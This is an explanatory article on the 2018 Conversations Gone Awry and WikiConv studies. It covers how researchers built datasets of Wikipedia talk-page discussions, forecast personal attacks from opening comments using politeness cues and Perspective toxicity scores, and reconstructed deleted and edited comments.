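# Conversations Gone Awry and WikiConv: research by Cornell, Jigsaw and Wikimedia on how online discussions turn hostile

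## The collaboration, and how it defined a conversation that goes awry

In 2018 researchers from Cornell University, Google's Jigsaw unit and the Wikimedia Foundation published two papers about how Wikipedia's volunteer editors talk to one another. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the first two comments of a discussion that starts out civil give any sign that it will end with one editor insulting another. In *WikiConv*, Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the history of the discussions, including comments later reworded or deleted. *Conversations Gone Awry* used an earlier version of the *WikiConv* dataset, according to the notes published with that dataset.

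Five people co-wrote both papers: Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Yiqing Hua of Cornell, Lucas Dixon and Nithum Thain of Jigsaw, and Dario Taraborelli of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Justine Zhang and Jonathan P. Chang, also of Cornell, joined them for the first paper, and Jeffery Sorensen of Jigsaw for the second. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's group contributed expertise in linguistics. He had already worked with Wikipedia discussions when, in 2013, he and four co-authors turned an established theory of politeness into patterns that a program can find in a sentence. Jigsaw, which began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas, contributed programs that score comments for toxicity. The Foundation's anti-harassment staff knew what editors complained about, and their discussions with the researchers helped decide which kind of quarrel the first paper would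 study.

Some of the collaborating organisations also funded the work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the US National Science Foundation, a Google Faculty Award, a gift from the Wikimedia Foundation and an award from CrowdFlower, whose platform they used to label their data. Hua and colleagues had a separate National Science Foundation grant. Both teams released their data and code, so other researchers could check the work without relying on the sponsors.

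### Talk pages and the search for personal attacks

Every Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page. In the University of Edinburgh guide *Talk Pages*, McAndrew and Rothmann describe an article's talk page as a place to discuss improvements and resolve disputes over content, not to chat about the subject. Editors comment by editing the page and signing what they add. Wikipedia keeps a public record of almost every past version, from which Zhang and colleagues drew roughly 50 million conversations on 16 million English-language talk pages.

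Jigsaw and the Foundation had already studied these pages together. In *Ex Machina* (2016), presented at a conference in April 2017, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon set out to measure how common personal attacks are. They had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, too many to read, so they paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to label about 116,000 of them. At least ten people judged each comment. Fewer than 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few for a program to learn from. The researchers therefore took about two thirds of the labelled comments from users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, choosing comments written around the time of the block. About 17% of those comments were attacks.

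Wulczyn and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items into classes. It used only the text of a single comment, and its best version worked from short runs of characters, which probably helped with deliberately misspelt swearwords. It performed about as well as the pooled judgement of three crowdworkers. When the researchers ran it on the comments from 2015, they found that attacks cluster. The comments directly before and after an attack on the same page were also attacks 15.6% of the time, against 0.7% around an ordinary comment. They thought this suggested that early intervention by a moderator could do a lot of good, and they listed the triggers of personal attacks among the questions still open. A classifier that judges each comment separately, after it has been posted, is little help in finding those triggers.

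Jigsaw made classifiers of this kind available to everyone through the Perspective API, a free online service it launched in February 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close on December 31, 2026. A website sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The main score is for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is a probability. According to an extract from the service's documentation that a user quoted on the code-sharing site GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight in ten people would perceive the remark as toxic.

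### What counts as derailment

Zhang and colleagues moved from the single comment to the conversation. They wanted cases of derailment, in which a civil discussion turns into a personal attack by one participant on another. In their dataset a conversation is "awry-turning" if it meets four conditions:

- The initial exchange (the first comment and the first reply) is civil, and so is everything after it up to the attack.
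- The attack comes in the third comment or later.
- The attacker wrote one of the two comments in the initial exchange.
- The target is somebody else in the conversation.

An "on-track" conversation also continues past the initial exchange, but stays civil throughout.

The most distinctive condition is that the attacker must be present from the start. Talk pages also attract vandals and trolls, but editors have less control over such people and can often ignore them. An editor who starts by cooperating and then turns on another editor is harder to explain, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks are especially disruptive on a site that depends on people working together. The condition is also practical, because it means the first two comments contain at least some of the attacker's own words.

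### How the researchers built the dataset

Only about 1% of comments were attacks, so reading conversations at random would have been impractical. Zhang and colleagues instead used Perspective scores to select candidates. A conversation was an on-track candidate if every comment scored below 0.4. It was an awry-turning candidate if a comment from the third onwards scored 0.6 or more and every earlier comment scored below 0.4. The gap between the thresholds keeps middling comments out of both groups. It does not guarantee civility, however, because a score just under 0.4, read as a probability, means that nearly four in ten readers would find the comment toxic.

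The researchers then reviewed a first batch by hand and kept 232 conversations that clearly began civil and ended in a personal attack. While building this "seed set", they saw where Perspective went wrong. It gave high scores to several comments that were sarcastic or self-deprecating, the sort of rough language that friendly colleagues use with each other. People would have to check Perspective's choices, so the researchers used the seed set for examples in the workers' instructions and for 82 test questions to weed out careless workers.

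In the first crowdsourcing job, three annotators read each conversation with the suspect comment highlighted and decided whether that comment was a personal attack. They also had to name the target. In trial runs, many annotators had counted attacks on groups, or on Wikipedia in general, as personal attacks. Asking for the target let the researchers remove those cases and made annotators read the whole conversation. The job covered 4,022 conversations, of which 3,218 were awry-turning candidates. The other 804 were on-track candidates, mixed in so that annotators would not see attacks almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues kept an awry-turning candidate only when all three annotators agreed that it ended in an attack on someone else in the conversation. That left 435, or 14% of the 3,218.

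Perspective was not necessarily wrong about the other 86%. Some presumably ended in attacks on outsiders or groups, and others in remarks that only two of the three annotators thought insulting. Zhang and colleagues required unanimity rather than a majority vote to remove ambiguous cases. One of their examples is a comment that editors must document whatever has received attention, "however ridiculous we find them". That could be a sneer at those things or a plain statement of policy.

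The second job checked whether the parts of the conversations meant to be civil were civil. Annotators in a trial had found full conversations too taxing, so the researchers cut them into snippets of three comments and asked whether any comment was toxic, which they defined more broadly than a personal attack. They left the final attack out of the snippets. If at least three annotators across a conversation's snippets found something toxic, the researchers discarded both that conversation and the one paired with it. This removed 30 pairs, 24 because the conversation that went awry had become toxic before the attack and 6 because the supposedly on-track one was not civil.

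Zhang and colleagues used a technique called matching, in which they paired each conversation that went awry with one from the same talk page that stayed on track. They did this so that a program couldn't score well just by learning which topics are touchy, since political and religious subjects attract more hostility than others. Where several pairings were possible, they chose the one closest in time, and they dropped any conversation without a match. One pair comes from the talk page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, the unexplained deaths of a group of hikers in the Soviet Union in 1959. Both conversations open with editors disagreeing about whether a source is good enough, and neither opening contains an insult, but one ended with an editor asking another, "What the hell is wrong with you?"

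Together with the seed set, the procedure produced 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, from 582 talk pages. The average conversation has 4.6 comments, so the attack often follows soon after the initial exchange. The seed set accounts for more than a third of the conversations that turned hostile, so many of the labels rest on the authors' own reading rather than on unanimous agreement among crowdworkers. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) reports that the collection has since grown to 4,188 conversations. Researchers were still training models on it in August 2026, for example in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026).

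### Hard cases

Blunt disagreement is supposed to count as civil. Both sets of instructions warned annotators against confusing disagreement with attack, and the second job included a separate question about disagreement so that they would keep the two apart. The distinction is still unclear. When the researchers sorted their early finds, they classed a comment about "this stupid suggestion" as uncivil disagreement rather than a personal attack. Yet their instructions defined a personal attack as covering disrespect towards a person's actions, comments or work, which would seem to include calling someone's suggestion stupid. Presumably some annotators read it one way and some the other, in which case the researchers would have discarded the conversation under the unanimity rule.

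The rule deliberately excludes outsiders who arrive only to insult people, which is easy to defend. But it also excludes an editor who joins at the third comment, argues reasonably for a while and then loses patience. Cases like this are derailments in the everyday sense and are probably common in discussions with many participants, yet the 2018 dataset leaves them out.

A rude first reply also disqualifies a conversation, since there is no civil opening left to study. So does a moderately rude comment anywhere before the attack, if Perspective scored it at 0.4 or above, although many quarrels get worse this way, one sharp remark after another. Later researchers have used different criteria. For *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a study of discussions among programmers on GitHub, two researchers went through 198 toxic threads looking for points where the conversation began to deteriorate before the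 toxic comment. They found such points in 159 threads and set aside another 34 as "sudden toxicity" because nothing had led up to the outburst. Under the 2018 rules, a sudden outburst could qualify if the attacker had been in the conversation from the start, but some of the threads that visibly deteriorated beforehand would not.

Subtle attacks cause the most trouble, because condescension or a veiled accusation of bad faith may contain no word that a classifier associates with toxicity. Perspective was trained on crowdworkers' labels of Wikipedia comments, much like the classifier in *Ex Machina*. That earlier study covered only "egregious and easily identifiable personal attacks", according to a post about it reproduced on downes.ca. A conversation that ends in a subtle attack may never become an awry-turning candidate. If all its comments score below 0.4, it can even become an on-track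 candidate, and removing it then takes three annotators. Some of the conversations labelled civil may therefore have ended with somebody feeling insulted, though how many is unknown.

### Precision at the expense of recall

Zhang and colleagues knowingly accepted these losses. At nearly every step, their procedure favours precision (the share of selected cases that are genuine) over recall (the share of all genuine cases that are selected). This seems the right choice for a first study, because any signal in two polite comments was likely to be faint, and many doubtful labels could have hidden it.

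The dataset cannot show how often Wikipedia discussions derail, because the researchers selected conversations so that half end in an attack, whereas attacks are rare on the site itself. It also cannot show what a typical derailment looks like, because its attacks are flagrant, and the warning signs before a flagrant attack may differ from those before a subtler one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtler attacks and suggest adding other evidence, such as editors blocking one another.

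That evidence would also include the judgement of Wikipedians, which the labels mostly lack. Wulczyn and colleagues had warned that they knew little about their crowdworkers, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's. The same concern applies to the 367 people who worked on the first job in 2018. Agreement among them was 67.8%, compared with 87.5% in the second job. Even with a definition, examples and the whole conversation, they often disagreed about whether an editor had made a personal attack.

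## What the first two comments reveal about a later attack

The two conversations from the Dyatlov Pass talk page show how little a reader has for predicting a later attack. In one, an editor asks "Why there's no mention of it here?", referring to a supposed clash with a foreign intelligence group. The editor admits that the sources are weak but thinks the claim deserves a mention anyway. Another editor asks in reply whether this means the article should include a bad source just because it exists. In the other conversation, an editor asks whether Wikipedia considers the St. Petersburg Times reliable. The editor says most of the article seems to rest on one story in that paper that speculates about UFOs, and offers to look for better sources and perhaps rewrite the article. The reply is "I would assume that it's as reliable as any other mainstream news source."

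The first conversation is the one that ended in an insult. Both open with a question, but the first editor demands an explanation, while the second hedges and offers to do some work. The reply to the first editor restates their argument in a less flattering form, while the reply to the second just answers the question. Zhang and colleagues tried to turn impressions like these into features, which are properties of a text that a program can count. They took some features from linguistic theory and used a program to derive others from Wikipedia discussions.

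### Politeness strategies

The theory comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who distinguished two broad ways of being polite. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example through thanks and greetings. Negative politeness makes a remark less of an imposition, for example through apologies, indirect requests and hedges such as "I think" or "it seems". Zhang and colleagues also counted signs of bluntness, including direct questions and sentences that begin with "you".

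To find these strategies, they used a method that *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) had introduced for requests. A parser first works out each sentence's grammar, including which word is the subject of which verb. A second program then searches the parsed sentences for set patterns, using word lists. For instance, it counts a hedge when a verb from a list of hedging verbs has a subject, as in "I suggest we start with".

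The same word can be polite in one part of a sentence and rude in another. The 2013 team paid people to rate nearly 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with five people rating each request. On a scale where the average request scores 0, Wikipedia requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start averaged −0.30. Requests that included thanks averaged 0.87, those with greetings 0.43 and those with hedges 0.14. Requests with direct questions averaged −0.27, and those with "you" at the start of a sentence averaged −0.30.

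The raters were judging requests, which they had to imagine receiving by email from a co-worker, and many talk-page comments are not requests. This difference matters less because Zhang and colleagues did not use the ratings to make their predictions. They recorded which of 19 strategies each comment contained, then used their own data to see whether each strategy was more common in conversations that led to an attack or in those that stayed civil. Relying on their own data was sensible, since they list "please" at the start of a sentence among the polite strategies, although the earlier raters had found it slightly rude.

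### Prompt types

A general theory of politeness has no category for offering to help with an article or complaining about a deleted edit. To capture these, Zhang and colleagues sorted comments into prompt types, classes of comments that tend to get the same kind of reply. They adapted the method from *Asking too much?* (Zhang, Spirling and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017), which applied it to 216,894 questions and answers from the British House of Commons. Questions asking whether a minister agreed with something tended to get the reply "I agree with my hon. Friend", while questions asking how a minister could justify something tended to get the reply that the questioner was wrong. Because the replies differ in this way, a program can use them to group questions by purpose without anyone labelling the questions first.

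For talk-page comments the method has four steps:

1. **Collect phrasings.** The program takes short fragments from the parse of each sentence, leaves out the noun phrases so that the topic disappears, and keeps the combinations that recur. "What is the minister going to do about" leaves "what is" and "going to do", but no minister.
2. **Factorise the replies.** The program builds a table, R, with a row for each phrasing and a column for each reply, showing which phrasings occur in which replies. Singular value decomposition then approximates the table as R ≈ U S Vᵀ. This replaces a very large number of columns with a few dimensions, each reflecting phrasings that tend to occur together. The rows of U give the position of each phrasing along these dimensions, the rows of V give the position of each reply, and S holds the weight of each dimension.
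3. **Place the prompts in the same space.** A second table, P, has the same columns, but each row now marks the replies to comments that contained a given phrasing. The program computes P̂ = P V S⁻¹. Multiplying by V adds up the positions of all the replies that a phrasing drew, and multiplying by S⁻¹ puts the result on the same scale as U. If "let me know" usually draws thanks, it ends up close to the phrasings that people use to say thank you.
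4. **Cluster.** The program groups phrasings whose positions in P̂ are close together. Each group is a prompt type.

The formula in the third step comes from requiring that P ≈ P̂ S Vᵀ, by analogy with the second step, and solving for P̂. The 2018 paper describes the columns of P as phrasings, but the multiplication only works if they are replies, as in the 2017 version.

Zhang and colleagues derived the types from a separate collection of talk-page conversations that were not labeled for attacks, so the program could not have fitted the types to the outcome. They chose six types after looking at the results. A larger number gave similar accuracy but left too few comments in each type. To classify a new comment, the program averages the positions of its phrasings and picks the nearest type, or none if all are far away. The names are the researchers' interpretation of what each type has in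 common.

| Prompt type | What the comments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual check | State or dispute facts in an article | "The census is not talking about families here." |
| Moderation | Rebuke someone or dispute a block or a reversed edit | "He's accused me of being a troll." |
| Coordination | Offer or ask for help with an article | "I could do with your help" |
| Casual remark | Make a chatty aside | "What's with this flag image?" |
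| Action statement | Request or explain an edit | "The page was deleted as self-promotion." |
| Opinion | Give or seek a view on an editing decision | "I think that it should be the other way around." |

### Which cues came before attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared the openings of the two classes by calculating a log-odds ratio for each cue. Suppose that 30 of 100 conversations that derailed and 20 of 100 that stayed civil open with a direct question. The odds of a direct question are 30 to 70, or 0.43, in the first group and 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the second. The ratio of these odds is 1.71, and its natural logarithm is 0.54. A positive number means that the cue is more common before attacks, a negative number means that it is more common in civil conversations, and zero means that it is equally common in both.

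Direct questions, factual checks and sentences starting with "you" were more common in the first comments of conversations that later derailed. Greetings, thanks, hedges, coordination prompts and opinion prompts were more common in the first comments of those that stayed civil. The first replies followed a broadly similar pattern, but pronouns mattered more. Replies that used "you" anywhere in a sentence were more common before attacks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these replies push back at the other editor. Sentences beginning with "I" or "we" were more common in civil conversations, where they may show a willingness to join in the work, the researchers suggest.

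Some of these findings may be due to chance. With 25 cues in each of two comments, there were 50 possible comparisons, and two or three of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Four results were not significant after the correction: factual checks, opinion prompts, thanks in the first comment, and hedges in the first comment when counted from a word list. The hedging result may still hold in part, because the program counts hedges in more than one way. Conversational Featurizer's *Politeness Strategies*, a guide to software that extracts the same cues, lists two hedge markers.

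Oddly, coordination prompts are not among the four failures. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for these prompts and below 0.01 or 0.001 for stronger effects. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the cue had nothing to do with the outcome.) If the exact p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the result would not remain significant after a correction for five or more comparisons. It seems safer to treat coordination as unconfirmed too. That leaves the firmest results as those for direct questions, an opening "you" and greetings in the first comment, and for pronouns in the reply.

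To check whether these patterns only reflect future attackers writing in a more hostile way from the start, Zhang and colleagues split the data by who spoke first. The future attacker opened the discussion in the first group, which had 608 conversations, including the matched civil ones. Both participants in this group tended to be direct, and the editor who replied was especially likely to use "you". This suggests that the second editor had noticed some hostility and was pushing back, perhaps making things worse. In the other group, of 662 conversations, the future attacker wrote the reply. The opening comments looked much more like those of civil discussions, and the warning signs became clearer when the attacker joined in. Even so, the first editor was somewhat more likely than usual to start a sentence with "you".

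So the signal comes mostly from the attacker. The split does not quite separate attackers from their targets, because the person eventually insulted may be a third editor who arrived later.

*Toxicity Ahead*, a study of GitHub discussions, offers some support. It compared comments where discussions began to deteriorate with ordinary comments, and found "you" and similar words in 61% of the former and 44% of the latter. Question words such as "why" and "how" appeared in 57% and 44%, respectively. The paper describes these associations as small to moderate. The first group of comments was also chosen because the discussions were already going wrong, so the result is better evidence of how people write in quarrels than of whether a civil opening predicts one.

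### Picking the conversation that derailed

A cue can be significantly more common before attacks and still be of little use for predicting them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could pick which of two matched conversations ended in an attack, given only their initial exchanges. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The program used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and combines the weighted features into a probability. To stop it from learning that certain talk pages have many quarrels, the researchers trained it on the pairs from all pages but one, tested it on the pairs from that page, and repeated this for each page.

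| Information used | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 5 | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 4 | 55.4% |
| Bag of words | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 12 | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 38 | 60.5% |
| Perspective toxicity scores | 2 | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and prompt types | 50 | 61.6% |
| All of the above two kinds, plus Perspective | 52 | 64.9% |
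| Human volunteers | – | 72.0% |

A "bag of words" records which words a text contains but not their order. It did worse than the 50 pragmatic cues (the politeness strategies and prompt types together), despite having a hundred times as many features. With 635 pairs, the 95% margin of error on each of the program's scores is about 4 percentage points. The pragmatic cues are therefore clearly better than guessing, but their lead over the bag of words is less certain, and their lead over Perspective is too small to mean anything. Knowing whether the editors were newcomers or anonymous did not help.

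The researchers had already used Perspective to select civil openings, so its predictions could rely only on differences among comments it had rated as fairly harmless. But its developers had trained it on many more labelled comments from the same kind of page, which gave it an advantage over the pragmatic cues. Zhang and colleagues call it "a perhaps unfair reference point" for this reason. Combining the two raised accuracy to 64.9%, so the pragmatic cues must pick up something that Perspective misses.

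The pragmatic cues evidently do more than detect a quarrel that is about to break out in the next comment. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, they were 67.4% accurate, while the bag of words and the lists of positive and negative words fell to the level of guessing. The margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so this doesn't show that the cues work better for distant attacks.

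### How good were the human guesses?

The 72% score for people comes from only 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100, or about 4.5 percentage points. Doubling that gives a margin of about 9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 81%. The program's best score, 64.9%, falls inside that range.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The 100 pairs came from the conversations that the researchers had checked by hand, while the program's score covers the whole dataset. Each human answer was the majority vote of three volunteers, which is usually more reliable than one person's guess. Zhang and colleagues describe the exercise as informal. It shows that people can do better than chance, but not whether they do better than the program.

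The program that used the pragmatic cues was right on 80% of the pairs that people also got right. The researchers don't give its score on the remaining 28 pairs. If its overall accuracy on the 100 was close to its usual 61.6%, it must have been wrong on nearly all of those 28, which would mean that the same openings misled both the program and people. When the researchers read conversations that both had misjudged, they found some that looked likely to derail but stayed civil because somebody kept calm or tried to repair the damage, which the first two comments could not have revealed.

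Picking the conversation that derailed from a pair is also easier than judging a single conversation, because exactly one of the two is certain to have derailed. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) tested the same first-exchange cues on single conversations from a larger Wikipedia dataset. Accuracy was about 59%, and the program wrongly flagged 40% of the conversations that stayed civil. On Reddit discussions, accuracy was only about 54%, where guessing would again give 50%. Later models do better by using the whole discussion. Volunteers in the human experiment in *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) also read on comment by comment, so their scores are not comparable with the 72%.

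### Would politer wording prevent attacks?

Zhang and colleagues' results are correlations, and they say that it would take randomised experiments to find out what causes a conversation to derail. They are therefore careful not to treat the list of cues as advice to say hello, hedge claims and avoid starting with "you".

Blunt wording may only be a symptom of existing tension. An editor who is already annoyed will probably ask more pointed questions, and may be more likely to lose their temper later however they word their first comment. Two editors may also have quarrelled before on other pages. Matching conversations by talk page does not rule out these possibilities or ensure that the matched disputes were equally serious. One may be about a comma and the other about an accusation of fraud in the same article.

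Research on "conversational receptiveness", wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, comes closer to an answer. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is another correlation, as a follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, points out. But the follow-up also reports preregistered experiments with American political opponents, in which training one person to write receptively made the other person's replies more receptive, and receptive wording improved how opponents rated each other.

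This is good evidence that one person's wording can change how another person responds. But the researchers measured the other person's language and opinions, not personal attacks. Their recipe also differs from the list of cues in the 2018 paper. Their scoring formula gives agreement or acknowledgement about seven times as much weight as hedges, so the experiments do not show that hedging alone helps much. Nautilus describes another experiment, in which people could accept a GPT chatbot's suggestions for making their messages more tactful. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but the outcome was again a rating, not a count of attacks.

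For a direct test, researchers would have to prompt a random selection of editors to soften their opening comments and then count the attacks that followed. The test would have to be large because attacks are rare. If one discussion in a hundred normally ended in an attack and the prompt prevented a fifth of those attacks, the researchers would need about 35,000 discussions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

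## WikiConv: reconstructing talk-page discussions with their edits and deletions

To count those attacks, researchers would have to include the ones that other editors had already deleted. A talk page is an ordinary wiki page, so anyone can remove an insult, reword a comment or move a whole discussion elsewhere, and the current version shows only the result.

The page also has no built-in record of who is replying to whom. By convention, editors start a discussion with a heading between equals signs and indent a reply by putting a colon in front of it, but some forget the colon or type their answer into the middle of somebody else's comment. Wikimedia's programmers face the same problem with DiscussionTools, their software for talk pages. A task on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker, proposes testing the DiscussionTools comment parser on heavily used pages in Arabic, Dutch, French and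 Hungarian, to cover as many of these conventions as possible.

Hua and colleagues reconstructed each discussion from Wikipedia's record of past versions of its talk pages, called revisions. A few revisions are missing because Wikipedia occasionally deletes one, for example when somebody has posted personal information, so some of the nastiest attacks may be missing too.

### Five actions and two links

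WikiConv breaks each discussion into conversational actions, of which there are five types:

- Creation: an editor starts a thread by adding a heading.
- Addition: an editor adds a new comment.
- Modification: an editor changes an existing comment.
- Deletion: an editor removes a comment or a heading.
- Restoration: an editor undoes a deletion.

Two types of link connect the actions. ReplyTo links a comment to the action it answers, and Parent links an action to the earlier one it changes. Actions that create, delete or restore a whole thread have no ReplyTo link.

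Suppose that Ana questions a source, Ben insults her, Carla deletes the insult and Ana then expands her comment. WikiConv would record five actions:

| Action | Revision | Editor | Type | Text | ReplyTo | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana | Creation | "Sources" | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | Ana | Addition | "The second source looks weak." | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | Ben | Addition | "Only an idiot would question it." | 2 | – |
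| 4 | 3 | Carla | Deletion | Ben's comment | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | Ana | Modification | "The second source looks weak. Can anyone find a better one?" | 1 | 2 |

The final page contains only the heading and Ana's request for a better source. A researcher who downloaded that page would conclude that nobody had answered her. WikiConv preserves the insult, its author and its place in the thread through the Parent link from action 4 to action 3. The order of the revisions also shows that Ana expanded her comment after the insult.

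### From revisions to actions

The program goes through each page's revisions from oldest to newest. A few pages had too many revisions for a machine to hold in memory while sorting them, so the program worked through the largest pages a few years at a time.

It then compares each revision with the one before, token by token (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark). It finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both versions in the same order. Between "The source looks weak" and "The second source looks very weak", that series is "The source looks weak", so the editor must have added "second" and "very". The editor removed any tokens that occur only in the older version.

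This comparison cannot distinguish a new comment from a change to an old one, so the program keeps a list of offsets, the positions on the page where comments begin. It records new text inside an existing comment as a modification and new text anywhere else as an addition.

To spot restorations, the program also keeps the 100 most recently deleted comments from each page and checks new text against them. It stores only comments of 10 to 1,000 characters. The lower limit stops it from mistaking a new "Thanks!" for a restored one, and the upper limit saves memory.

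These limits must cause some mistakes. If a vandal wipes a page with 300 comments and another editor restores it, at most 100 of them can match the list. The program would presumably record the rest as new comments by the restoring editor. Long comments may be a bigger problem than the upper limit allows for. Messages in *WAC*, a later collection built partly from WikiConv, average more than 1,000 characters (Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues, 2020), although a few very long messages could account for much of that.

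Finally, the program removes Wikipedia's formatting codes. This fails for about one action in 200,000, and the program then keeps the raw text.

### Scale and accuracy

Hua and colleagues ran the program on copies of Wikipedia retrieved on July 1, 2018. The English part covers 24 million talk pages and 4.4 million users, with about 91 million conversations and 212 million actions. Because the program has no rules specific to English, they also ran it on the Chinese, German, Greek and Russian Wikipedias.

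They checked the results by hand in English and Chinese only, using at least 100 examples of each type of action. The English results were:

| Action type | Share of actions | Type correct | Boundaries of the text correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 39% | 100% | 96% |
| Modification | 13% | 95% | 97% |
| Deletion | 24% | 96% | 94% |
| Restoration | 3% | 98% | 84% |
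| All actions | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Modifications, deletions and restorations make up 40% of the total, and a study that looked only at new comments would miss all of them.

Most of the 91 million "conversations" must be very short. Creations and additions total about 127 million, or 1.4 per conversation, so more than half of the conversations must contain only one of these actions. Cécillon and colleagues point out that many talk-page messages just explain a change to an article and need no reply. The number of real discussions is therefore much smaller than 91 million.

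The ReplyTo links were correct in 98% of the English actions and the Parent links in 99%. The program did worst on restorations, misjudging where the restored text began or ended in about one case in six, but restorations are too rare to affect the overall score much. In Chinese the program also assigned the right type 98% of the time, but it got the boundaries of modifications right in only 84% of cases. The German, Greek and Russian parts had no such check.

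About a quarter of the English errors came from behaviour that a person could follow but the program could not, such as moving a discussion to another talk page. Another tenth came from the software for parsing pages and comparing texts. The researchers could not interpret the edits that caused the rest.

When Cécillon and colleagues used the data, they also found that many "modifications" are really replies, because editors often answer by typing inside the comment they are answering. This is hard to reconcile with the 95% score for modifications, unless the people checking followed the program's rule that any text added inside a comment is a modification. A researcher studying how editors reword their own comments would at least need to check that the same person wrote both versions.

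### Whose language editors echo

Hua and colleagues used the data to revisit two earlier findings. One was about linguistic coordination, the tendency to adopt another person's language patterns when replying to them. A 2012 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and others used 5,657 user talk pages, which belong to individual editors, and found that people coordinate more with those of higher status.

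With WikiConv, the researchers could track the owners of those pages across the site. They compared 4 million additions from before 2012 in three places: an editor's own talk page, other people's talk pages and the talk pages of articles. They included only editors who had written enough in all three, so that differences between groups of editors would not be mistaken for differences between places. Editors echoed others most on their own talk pages and least on other people's.

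Hua and colleagues suggest that people may perceive status or respect differently on their own page, but acknowledge that this is a guess. People also visit an editor's page for different reasons, perhaps to ask for help or to complain about an edit, and the comparison does not separate the effect of where people talk from the effect of what they talk about.

### How often editors delete toxic comments

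The other finding concerned moderation. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn and colleagues had estimated that moderators warned or blocked the attacker after 17.9% of personal attacks. They had no structured record of deletions, so they could not count the attacks that somebody had simply removed.

Hua and colleagues scored every creation and addition with Perspective. They used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled to choose a cut-off that balanced false alarms and missed cases. At that cut-off, 86% of the labelled comments that Perspective flagged were toxic, and it caught 84% of the toxic ones. Within a day, someone other than the author had deleted nearly 33% of the comments flagged as toxic and over 82% of those flagged as severely toxic by a separate Perspective score.

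These rates complement the 17.9% figure but cannot replace it. Deletion removes a comment, while a warning or block is aimed at its author, and either can happen without the other. The studies also counted different things, since toxicity covers more than personal attacks. The 33% and 17.9% figures cannot be added together, because some comments led to both responses. Hua and colleagues conclude that moderation is more common than the earlier estimate suggested, which is fair if moderation includes deletion.

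The 33% figure probably understates how often editors deleted comments that really were toxic. Labelled collections like the one from *Ex Machina* deliberately include extra abuse. In that project's toxicity labels, 11.5% of comments were toxic, compared with roughly 1% on the real site. If the cut-off came from a similar mixture, Perspective was wrongly flagging about 1.8% of harmless comments. Because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by about 99 to 1 on the real site, only about a third of the flagged comments would be toxic, and editors had little reason to delete the rest.

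Cécillon and colleagues provide some support for this rough calculation. They describe *PreTox*, a dataset whose creators labelled WikiConv comments automatically using deletions and Perspective scores. In a hand-checked sample of 100 messages, the labels had a precision of only 51%.

Some deletions have nothing to do with moderation. Editors clear old discussions from their pages or move them elsewhere, and WikiConv cannot track a discussion to a new page. Hua and colleagues plotted the deletion rate for comments in general as a baseline, which helps distinguish routine tidying from responses to abuse. Even when an insult is deleted promptly, its target may already have read it, since that can happen within minutes.

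### Perspective's weaknesses and closure

Both deletion rates depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw will shut down on December 31, 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and argued that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it.

One of their criticisms is that Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. WikiConv contains most of this information, but its toxicity scores are not based on it. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If that was already true in 2018, an insult at the end of a long talk-page comment would have had no effect on its score.

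They also dispute the usual reading of the score as a probability. They say it does not match the share of people who would call a comment toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection of comments, half of them toxic. This casts doubt on the explanation in Perspective's own documentation. It matters less for the WikiConv analysis, because the researchers chose their cut-off by comparing scores with human labels.

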